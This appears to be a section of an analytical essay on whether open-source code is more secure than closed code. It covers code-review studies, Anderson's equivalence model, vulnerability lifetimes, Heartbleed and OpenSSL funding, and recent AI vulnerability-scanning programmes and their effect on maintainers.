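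Complicated files that are changed frequently tend to attract more developers and reviewers, and in Firefox and the Linux kernel both complexity and frequent change are associated with vulnerabilities. Files with more reviewers can therefore have more vulnerabilities even if the reviewers don't make the code less secure. Similarly, hospital patients who see many doctors are more likely to die than those who see one, because the sickest patients see more doctors.

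To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a project has 1,000 simple files and 100 complicated ones. When developers submit them, 2% of the simple files and 30% of the complicated ones contain a vulnerability. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding a vulnerability, and the project assigns one reviewer to each simple file and four to each complicated one.

After one reviewer checks each simple file, 1.6% of them are still vulnerable. Each complicated file has four reviewers, and the chance that all four miss its vulnerability is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so about 12.3% of these files are still vulnerable. After review, the complicated files are nearly eight times as likely to be vulnerable as the simple ones, although review removed 59% of the vulnerabilities in the complicated files and only 20% of those in the simple files.

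The finding about reviewers' experience is harder to explain this way. A sensible project would send its riskiest changes to reviewers with security experience, so the files they reviewed should look worse, but they looked better. The finding also agrees with the Zurich experiments, where paying attention to security and knowing about it mattered more than having read the code. Still, a project that can assign experienced reviewers may be better run in other ways too.

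Braz and colleagues cite a 2017 study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, in which Christopher Thompson and David Wagner concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Braz and colleagues also cite work on Chromium in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Both findings could be correct, since a rare comment can still prevent a serious vulnerability.

### Do careful projects report fewer vulnerabilities?

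A company choosing a gateway can look up whether the project reviews its code. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, tested whether this kind of information predicts how many vulnerabilities people report. They compared vulnerability counts for 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with results from Scorecard, which scores each security practice from 0 to 10 and combines these into an overall score.

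Packages with better scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Each additional point was associated with about 0.5 more, but the overall score explained only 4% of the variation between packages. Models that used the individual practices explained at most 12%.

Zahan and colleagues found that code review was among the practices that helped most in predicting a package's vulnerability count. That doesn't mean code review lowered the count, because a practice can predict it simply by being common in packages that get a lot of attention. They say that adopting the most important practices will improve security, which goes further than their models can support, though they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that other factors may explain the relationship.

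The most obvious of these is popularity. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads, and people search harder for vulnerabilities in software that many others depend on. A low count of reported vulnerabilities can therefore be misleading, which is also why OpenShell's 18 CVEs were hard to interpret. If researchers have found half of the 20 vulnerabilities in a carefully reviewed gateway and 5% of the 60 in a neglected one, the first has 10 reports and the second has three. A company that chose the gateway with fewer reports would get the less secure one.

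Public databases may list only a small share of the vulnerabilities that exist. Zahan and colleagues mention OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system in which other researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities using five detection techniques, at a time when it had 11 CVEs. Some of the 1,047 may not be serious, but with a gap this wide, a difference of one or two CVEs between projects means very little.

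The choice of packages also limits the study. The researchers had scores for almost 960,000 packages but kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability, about 0.25% of the total. Any package that code review had kept free of reported vulnerabilities would be excluded. The study can therefore only show whether practices are associated with fewer reports among packages that already have some.

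Timing could also reverse the apparent effect. Scorecard's scores covered the previous 90 days of activity, but the vulnerabilities could be years old. A project that introduced code review after a series of vulnerabilities would get a good score and still have a long list of old reports. Scorecard also checks only whether somebody approved a change, not whether that person looked for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, looking for security problems raised the rate at which reviewers found the logged password from almost never to about half the time.

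*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), a more recent study of npm, examines Scorecard practices and security outcomes using control variables that the earlier analysis lacked. Controls are the right way to account for popularity, but researchers can control only for what they can measure. Nobody records how many hours people have spent looking for vulnerabilities in each package, and download counts are a poor substitute.

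### Reviewing code and publishing it

Almost none of this evidence is about publishing source code. The developers in the experiments read code that researchers gave them, and would have done equally well if it had come from closed software. Chromium OS is open source, but the reviews that Paul and colleagues studied were a condition for accepting a change. Companies can require the same for closed software, and Microsoft, among others, has made code review part of its process. Every package in Zahan and colleagues' study had a GitHub repository, so there were no closed packages to compare.

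Publishing the code makes it possible for outsiders to read it, usually after its release and without being asked. They may be more useful than their numbers suggest, because an outsider who specialises in access control can find vulnerabilities that all the project's own reviewers would miss. This reduces b in the formula, which adding reviewers from the same team can't do. A supplier can get much of this benefit without publishing the code by hiring an outside specialist to audit it. Publishing also lets specialists whom the supplier would never have thought of hiring read the code, but it doesn't ensure that any of them will.

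To measure this benefit, researchers would have to record who found each vulnerability, whether that person worked for the project, and whether they found it by reading the source code or by testing the running program. They would also need to know how many outsiders had looked and found nothing, which public vulnerability records almost never include.

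## Whether open code is more secure than closed code

Publishing source code lets both attackers and defenders read it. If this helps both equally, it makes no difference to overall security. Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) argues that it does help both equally under ideal conditions. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, later gave a fuller version of the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

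### Anderson's argument that the effects cancel

Engineers use reliability growth models to predict how a program's failure rate falls as people test it and fix the bugs they find. Anderson treats vulnerabilities as a kind of bug and anyone who searches for them, whether defender or attacker, as a tester.

Suppose bug i has a small probability Eᵢ of showing up in any one hour of testing. The chance that it is still undiscovered after t hours is e^(-Eᵢt). The program's failure rate at that point is the sum, over all the bugs, of the chance that each is still there times the rate at which it shows up:

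E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(-Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

Testing removes the easy bugs early, and the hardest ones remain but almost never show up. After t hours of testing, most failures therefore come from bugs in between, which take about t hours to find. If the program has bugs of every level of difficulty, there are always some of these, so the failure rate falls slowly. It is about K/t, so doubling the testing time halves it, and K depends on the code's initial quality.

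Now suppose nobody outside or inside has the source code, and finding each bug takes λ times as long. This slows an attacker down by a factor of λ. But the defenders' t hours of testing have also achieved only as much as t/λ hours with the source code would have. The attacker's rate of success is therefore:

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

This is the same as before, because the two λs cancel.

For example, suppose K = 1 and defenders have tested a gateway for 10,000 hours. If everyone has the source code, an attacker needs 10,000 hours on average to find a vulnerability. If nobody has it and λ = 5, the defenders have removed only the bugs that 2,000 hours of testing with the source code would have revealed. An attacker with the source code would need 2,000 hours on average to find a remaining bug, but an attacker without it needs five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours. Anderson cites an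 estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

The result holds for large systems whose bugs are independent, where testers search at random and developers fix each bug as soon as someone finds it. He doesn't conclude that open and closed products are equally secure in practice. The result is mainly useful for showing which departures from these conditions would favour open or closed code.

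### What breaks the symmetry

A closed supplier's own staff have the source code, but Anderson argues that their testing soon becomes a small part of the total, because a large commercial product may have tens of thousands of outside testers. That is plausible for an operating system but less so for a new agent gateway.

His model can be extended to this case. If staff spend a hours testing with the source code and outsiders spend b hours, an attacker needs (a + b)/K hours when the code is public and (λa + b)/K hours when it is secret. With K = 1, λ = 5, a = 2,000 and b = 8,000, the attacker needs 10,000 hours when the code is public and 18,000 when it is secret. With these values, publishing the code improves security in this model only if it attracts more than 8,000 extra hours of outside testing.

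The cancellation also depends on some bugs being much harder to find than others. Suppose instead that a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and that each takes an average of 10,000 hours to find with the source code and 50,000 without it. The table shows how long an attacker needs to find any one of the remaining vulnerabilities.

| Defenders' testing | Left if open | Attacker's time if open | Left if closed | Attacker's time if closed |
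|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 90 | 111 hours | 98 | 510 hours |
| 20,000 hours | 14 | 739 hours | 67 | 746 hours |
| 40,000 hours | 2 | 5,460 hours | 45 | 1,113 hours |

When defenders have done little testing, closed code is more secure because secrecy slows the attacker and prevents few discoveries by defenders. At about 20,000 hours of testing, open and closed programs are equally secure. After that, the open program is safer because its defenders have removed nearly all the vulnerabilities. Publishing the code of a neglected project can therefore make it less secure.

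An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while defenders have to find them all. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find. An attacker can expect to find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. Real products have far fewer vulnerabilities, but in a system like Anderson's, more testing hardly helps, so slowing down the attacker helps more than speeding up the defender.

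Slow fixing also favours attackers. Anderson mentions a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems after customers had reported them eight times. Customers may then wait to install a fix in case it breaks something. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned whether finding vulnerabilities improves software enough to justify the effort. If software has many vulnerabilities, fixing one makes an updated system only slightly harder to attack, but announcing it makes every system without the update much easier to attack.

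A newly discovered type of attack can also give attackers a temporary advantage against open code. They can search public code for places where the attack might work, whereas for a closed product they first have to build tests. Defenders can search the public code just as quickly, but they still have to write and distribute a fix.

### Secrecy as a defence

The argument for secrecy is that it makes attackers' work harder, as λ does in the model. The usual reply is that an attacker who has a copy of the program can study it without the source code. A disassembler turns a compiled program back into the processor's instructions, which a skilled person can read, though slowly. As Anderson notes, the compiled code can still be difficult to patch. An attacker who expects to profit may be willing to read through the instructions, but a volunteer who might have reported a flaw probably isn't, because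 the work is tedious.

How well secrecy protects a product depends on how the supplier delivers it. Users who install a gateway written in Python receive mostly readable code, so refusing to publish the repository would hide little. If the supplier runs the gateway on its own servers, attackers never get a copy and can only send it requests. Secrecy hinders them much more in that case, but it also shuts out independent researchers, who may need the supplier's permission even to test the service.

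In *Increased security through open source* (2008, first published in 2007), Hoepman and Jacobs argue that full openness gives the most security. They accept that opening an existing system increases its exposure at first, because attackers can learn about its vulnerabilities. But other people can then measure that exposure, whereas users of a closed system may think it is safe when attackers already know its flaws. Users of open software can also fix a vulnerability themselves, or pay someone to fix it, without waiting for the supplier.

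Anderson's model doesn't include this last benefit, which matters most when a supplier is slow or has gone out of business. The benefit of assessing the code is harder to obtain, because most companies can't evaluate a sandbox's source code and have to trust somebody else's judgement.

Secrecy can make a system seem safer than it is, as it did with the security processors that protect bank customers' PINs. According to Anderson, the processors had been in use for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken notice of them, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. The researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity may have protected the banks until then, but it also left them dependent on devices with many related weaknesses.

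### Comparing published vulnerabilities

Guido Schryen and Eliot Rich (2010) compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used open and closed packages, including operating systems, databases, web browsers and office software. They found that the severity of vulnerabilities depended on the type of application, and that patching depended on the particular developers' policy. Whether the code was open or closed did not determine either.

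Seventeen packages are too few to rule out a moderate difference, particularly when they do such different jobs. The result still suggests that a company should look at how a supplier handles vulnerabilities before considering the licence.

A larger sample of published vulnerabilities still couldn't show whether open or closed software has fewer, because the count depends partly on how much effort people put in, as it did for the packages that Zahan and colleagues studied. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the Tomcat server. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them, rather than declining as it should if fixes were using up the supply of vulnerabilities.

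Comparing open and closed products by their published vulnerabilities can also be misleading. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out that suppliers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it, more often in proprietary software. An open project's repository at least leaves a public record of the change. If two products each have 40 vulnerabilities and developers fix 20 in each, the open project might publish 18 CVEs and the closed supplier 6, although the products are equally secure.

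Anderson suggested studying a program that has split into an open and a closed version. Both versions would start with the same bugs, which would remove one of the largest differences between products. Researchers would still have to measure how much time people spent testing each version.

### How long vulnerabilities stay in open code

A more direct test of Raymond's claim that openness makes bugs easy to find is the vulnerability lifetime, the time between a vulnerability entering the code and being fixed. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter measured lifetimes in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. Of the 140 vulnerabilities they traced, all reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the first version they studied.

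It took at least 2.6 years after that version's release for people to report half of its vulnerabilities, and longer if some were still unreported when the study ended. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, says this seems to refute Raymond's argument. The result is evidence against the claim that someone will find nearly every vulnerability quickly, but it doesn't show that closed software does better, because the study didn't include a closed system for comparison.

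The longer trend was more encouraging. Reports of vulnerabilities from the original version fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a reliability growth model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about 68% of the original version's vulnerabilities had been found. But they had no record of how many people were searching, how skilled those people were or how long they spent, so less searching could explain part of the fall. Rescorla, using less precise data on other systems, had been unable to rule out a constant rate of discovery.

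Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated vulnerability lifetimes from the change histories of 11 open-source projects, using a dataset of 5,914 CVEs. They tested their method on 1,171 of these for which they already knew which change had introduced the vulnerability. Its average error was about 117 days, which is small compared with the lifetimes.

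| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis tool) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All CVEs | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4.1 years, which means that about 22% of the vulnerabilities were fixed within a year and about 9% lasted more than ten years. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that have been found, and any still hidden would raise the average.

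Severe vulnerabilities don't seem to have shorter lifetimes. The Linux developer Kees Cook (codeblog, 2016) found that 34 high-severity vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel lasted an average of 6.4 years, compared with 5.0 years for 186 low-severity ones. The two critical vulnerabilities lasted an average of 3.3 years, but two are too few to establish a difference.

Vulnerabilities in other samples had shorter lifetimes, but still long for a security product. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* examined 3,663 vulnerabilities and found that half remained unfixed for more than a year.

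The average lifetime of a project's vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of how good its reviewers are, because a vulnerability can't be older than the code that contains it. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, average lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year, and in the projects they examined closely, lifetimes tended to rise and fall with the age of the code. Two of OpenShell's worst flaws were short-lived, but the product was new. It could now contain a flaw with a seven-year lifetime, which nobody would find until 2033.

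Some evidence suggests that searching for vulnerabilities helps. The vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code in the same project, which Alexopoulos and colleagues interpret as a sign that finding and fixing vulnerabilities shortens users' exposure. In Chromium, this age gap widened over time, possibly because the older code is becoming safer. The gap could also have widened because fewer people examine the old code, though Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is unlikely.

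### Heartbleed and the money behind OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections between computers. In 2014, many of the world's websites and more than a billion Android devices used it. A vulnerability in OpenSSL called Heartbleed let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and the private keys that protect the server's connections. An estimated 24 to 55% of popular websites that used encryption were exposed.

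The mistake was a missing check on the length of a message. It was in released code for almost 25 months, from the release of version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012 until it became public on 7 April 2014. One of OpenSSL's developers had reviewed the change before accepting it. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, within days of each other. The Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests programs while they run, and this kind of testing also works on closed software.

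Heartbleed lasted twenty-five months, which is short for an OpenSSL vulnerability, since the average was seven years. It became the best-known example because so many systems shared the library.

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that the project had two main developers at the time, neither working on it full time, and received about $2,000 a year in donations. At $100 an hour, that would have paid for 20 hours of work. To read version 1.0.1 once in that time, a reviewer would have had to read about 5,000 program statements an hour. The project had almost 1,500 unresolved issues and no policy for handling vulnerabilities. Its developers had fixed bugs reported by Coverity, an automated code scanner, but between January 2009 and May 2014 no record of a code change mentioned it.

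After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support open-source projects that the internet depends on. It funded two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the OpenSSL project had 15 members. From July 2014 a core member had to review and approve every change. The team also simplified the code, wrote more tests and adopted fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs to see whether it fails.

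| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Average per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average CVSS score | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Only 5 of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already in the public code before Heartbleed, so the earlier average of four reports a year was a poor measure of OpenSSL's security.

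It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the money. Heartbleed also made OpenSSL famous, and outside researchers began examining it at the same time. The number of code contributors rose from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 afterwards, although 331 of those who contributed afterwards made only one change. Only one vulnerability report credits the paid audit team, so the audit accounts for little of the increase in reports. The 16 reports that mention a technique all cite fuzzing, and nine cite a fuzzing service that Google provides to open-source projects. Walden studied only OpenSSL, without a similar unfunded project for comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of funding from that of attention.

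OpenSSL's history shows the difference between having permission to review code and having the resources to do it. Everyone had been allowed to read the code since 1998, and thousands of companies that depended on it had good reason to. But each could benefit from someone else's review without paying for it, and most of the vulnerabilities found from 2014 to 2016 had survived until developers and researchers put in far more work. A company choosing a shared agent security layer should therefore ask the supplier, whether its code is open or closed, whom it pays to look for vulnerabilities and for how many hours.

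Permission to change the code became valuable once people were prepared to do the work. Soon after Heartbleed, Google and the OpenBSD project each made their own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL and LibreSSL, and began removing old code. They didn't need the OpenSSL project's agreement, whereas users of a closed library would have had to either wait for its supplier to make the changes or switch to another library.

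## AI systems that read source code, for defenders and attackers

In 2026, an AI scan of the entire source code of Discourse, a widely used open-source forum program, cost $2,000 at full price and about $50 on a subsidised subscription (Discourse, 2026). The year before, the company behind Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans. The full price of the AI scan is roughly what OpenSSL received in donations each year before Heartbleed.

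At these prices, the argument for open source no longer has to depend on volunteers reading the vulnerable code and recognising the flaw. But attackers can buy the same scans, and finding a flaw protects nobody until a developer fixes it.

### How an AI system searches code

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used it on open-source projects:

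1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or reads data from the internet gets a 5.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked files, a separate agent reads each one and forms a hypothesis, such as that the code never checks the length of a message.
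4. The agent runs the program to test the hypothesis, then revises it, drops it or keeps it.
5. If the hypothesis holds up, the agent writes a report with instructions for reproducing the problem.
6. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the problem is real and important.

People then check the most serious findings before anyone contacts the developers who maintain the project. Discourse uses a similar process. Its staff see a finding only if an agent has written a test that fails because of the suspected vulnerability. The process also produces a draft fix.

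False reports usually begin as plausible hypotheses. A model may flag a function for not checking a number even though every caller has already checked it. Tests can mislead too. For example, an agent may call an internal function directly and crash it with input that no attacker could send.

Good testing matters because most hypotheses may be wrong. Suppose a scan of a gateway produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are real vulnerabilities. If a second reading of the code keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others, the maintainers receive 45 real vulnerabilities and 190 false reports. If a test on the running program keeps 80% of the real ones and 1% of the others, they receive 40 real vulnerabilities but only about 10 false reports.

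Memory errors are much easier to test for than some other flaws. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, so the agent can confirm a suspected error. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real. They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are so easy to verify. An access-control mistake may not crash anything, and recognising one requires knowing who should be allowed to do what. A low rate of false reports for memory errors is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a scan of a gateway's permission checks would be.

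### What the scans found

Google's Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's security team, found its first real vulnerability, in the database engine SQLite, in October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, according to Google Project Zero (2024). In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*). According to Storyboard18's *Google's AI bug hunter reports 20 new security flaws* (2025), the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert was involved in the final check. The total doesn't show how many of the reports the maintainers confirmed or how many false leads the agent produced.

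Google also credits Big Sleep with finding a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about, as The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports. SQLite released a fix in late June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Google combined the agent's work with its own intelligence about the attackers, which outsiders can't check. If the claim is right, attackers found a flaw in very widely used open code before defenders did, and defenders found it just in time.

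The security company AISLE has the clearest record of confirmed findings. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE found 3 of the 4 vulnerabilities OpenSSL announced in September 2025, all 12 in January 2026 and 5 of the 7 in April, for a total of 20 out of 23. OpenSSL's developers accepted all 20 as vulnerabilities and adopted AISLE's own fixes for half of them.

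Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE's claim to the original discovery of all twelve January vulnerabilities. For one of them, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a finder from another company. That flaw affects no version before 3.4.0, so it was fairly new. Others dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, and had gone unnoticed through Heartbleed, the paid audit that followed and years of fuzzing.

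AISLE sells this kind of analysis, and its count of 20 leaves out any reports that OpenSSL rejected. Its large share of the total also depends on how much effort others put into looking. Still, AISLE found flaws that had been in OpenSSL for 27 years, which is good evidence that AI can catch what human reviewers miss.

The oldest vulnerability that Carlini and colleagues describe was also 27 years old. It let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, the operating system whose vulnerability lifetimes Ozment and Schechter had measured. Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, including one from 2010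 that heavy fuzzing had not found in 16 years. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider the 2010 flaw critical.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard on its wider search of open-source code. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which include every distinct crash or hypothesis. Security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. This count includes duplicates and problems that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sends the firms the findings it considers most serious first, so the 94% may not hold for the rest.

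The model's severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They judged 91% to be real but only 62% to be high or critical.

None of these figures is the number of findings that maintainers confirmed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had "acknowledged" 3,635, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "acknowledged" means only that the maintainers had replied. The best available measure of confirmed findings is the 629 that maintainers had fixed.

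Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the company hasn't changed the details. In June, the security company VulnCheck found that the list of fingerprints was missing the one CVE named in Anthropic's original announcement. The November dashboard includes it.

### More findings than maintainers can fix

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that a huge number of other products include. In his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he writes that people at first sent the project worthless security reports written with AI, and that curl closed its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding vulnerabilities. From about March 2026 the reports were good, but there were so many that he calls the situation "high quality chaos".

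Another post on daniel.haxx.se covers 45 AI findings, 41 of which were real problems. Most were trivial, and no user was known to have run into them. Eleven were still open when Stenberg wrote the post.

Correct reports can take more work than false ones, because someone has to fix the problem as well as check the report. If checking a report takes an hour and fixing a problem takes five more, a batch of 45 reports takes 70 hours when 5 of them are correct and 250 hours when 41 are.

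Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl. An anonymous web page, *Q&A*, says the model reported five, of which three were false and one was an ordinary bug. The page wrongly calls Mythos a research group, so its breakdown is less reliable than the statement from Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Curl's developers had already dealt with many reports from other AI tools, which may be why so little was left to find.

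Anthropic's figures show the same gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities across hundreds of projects. The May counts of reports, projects and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that quotes the dashboard as it was at the time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
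| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known fix doubled, but the number without one almost tripled, to 4,458. Over these 164 days, reports increased by about 21 a day and fixes by about 3. Not all of the 4,458 are open vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request, and it may have missed fixes that projects didn't announce.

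The average project had received seven or eight reports. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, so a project that handled eight such flaws one at a time would need 16 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days after which finders usually publish the details. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Projects with paid staff cope better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that companies used another of its models to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. For a shared gateway, the number of people available to write and test fixes may now matter more than the number reading the code.

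### Whether cheap scanning is a reason to close the code

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its production code after five years as an open-source company. It still publishes a separate version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy. Pumfleet argues in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that AI can search public code systematically, so publishing it is like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He adds that scanners from different companies find different vulnerabilities, so no single scan can establish that the code is safe.

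The public code had contained at least one serious flaw, a vulnerability published in January that let an attacker take over any user's account (GCVE, 2026). Cal.com had fixed it by then, and the record listed no known attacks. We would need to know who found the flaw, and whether they found it by reading the code, to tell whether openness helped or hurt here.

It's FOSS points out that Cal.com's production code had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. Outsiders who read the public code were therefore no longer reading the code customers used, which reduced both the danger and the benefit of leaving the old version public.

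In a reply to Cal.com, Discourse argues that AI can attack a running service or a compiled program without the source code. It adds that web applications send much of their code to the user's browser anyway, and that closing the rest mainly reduces the number of defenders who can inspect it. As evidence, Discourse says a recent monthly release fixed 50 security issues that its own AI scans had found.

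Those 50 fixes are good evidence that scanning helps but weak evidence that openness does, because Discourse's own staff ran the scans, and a closed company's staff can do the same with their own code. Discourse does say that public code creates useful urgency, because a company that expects attackers to read its code has more reason to scan it first. It also suspects that Cal.com's real motive was competition. But Discourse has built its business reputation on open source, so neither company is a neutral judge.

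Cal.com could have made a better argument against publishing its code, which is that AI lets a small company do far more of its own testing. In the extension of Anderson's model used earlier, publishing improves security only if it attracts more than (λ-1)a extra hours of outside testing, where a is the staff's own hours and λ is how many times slower testing is without the code. With λ = 5, if AI raises a from 2,000 hours to the equivalent of 10,000, the outside testing needed rises from 8,000 hours to 40,000.

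But AI may also reduce λ by making it easier to study software without the source code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in closed-source programs by reverse-engineering them. If λ falls to 2, publishing has to attract only 10,000 extra hours. Nobody has published a measurement of λ for these models, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

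Secrecy also fails if someone steals the code. Google's security company Mandiant used AI agents to scan private code that attackers had stolen from a corporate network. It found more than 100 verified, high-severity vulnerabilities in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The thieves could have run a similar scan. A company that relied on secrecy instead of scanning its code would then have many flaws to fix at once.

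Defenders have the advantage of being able to scan their code before release, whether it is open or closed. Suppose one scan has a 60% chance of finding a particular vulnerability, and attackers use the same tool. If the developers scan once and fix what they find, an attacker's single scan has a 24% chance of finding the vulnerability after release. If the developers scan three times, this falls to about 4%. At Discourse's full price, three scans would cost $6,000, and every user of a shared gateway would benefit.

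Like a human reviewer, a model that never recognises a certain kind of flaw won't find it by checking the code again. An attacker with the same model won't find it either, but one with a different or better model might. Pumfleet's observation that different scanners find different vulnerabilities is therefore a good reason for defenders to use several.

Open projects do have a disadvantage when they fix a flaw, because the fix appears in a public repository. Attackers can see which code changed, sometimes before users can install the new version. AI makes this more dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned an already fixed Linux flaw into a working attack in half a day, for under $1,000. Attackers can also compare old and new versions of a closed program, but the changes are usually harder to identify.

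Public bodies have had the same debate. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told its staff to make all code repositories private by default from 11 May 2026 (Digital Health News, *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, says the decision followed vulnerability reports from Anthropic's project. Three days after the deadline, two UK government bodies published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which recommends keeping code open by default. It says teams that want an exception should describe the attacker, what publishing the code would add and how that could realistically lead to harm. It also tells teams to fix flaws faster, whether their code is open or closed.

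In *Open by Default After AI* (Open Source Security Foundation, 2026), Kimmich and John criticise NHS England for closing several hundred repositories without publishing such an analysis. They found no evidence that the closures had taken any meaningful advantage away from attackers.

Closing the repository of an agent gateway or sandbox hides little unless the supplier runs the software on its own servers. Even then, secrecy only delays attackers, and its value depends on whether the supplier uses that time to find and fix flaws.

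### Scans of the software beneath agent sandboxes

AI systems have already found flaws in components that sandboxes rely on. Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, which isolates programs in small virtual machines, and a medium-severity one in runc, which Docker and Kubernetes commonly use to start containers. It also lists a critical flaw in WebAssembly Micro Runtime, which runs programs in a restricted environment. Sandboxes from several suppliers can share components like these.

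The dashboard doesn't list OpenShell or LiteLLM. Anthropic may still have scanned either one, because it names a project only after the disclosure period for a finding has ended. The public entries for OpenShell's two best-documented CVEs don't resolve this, because they don't list who found the vulnerabilities.

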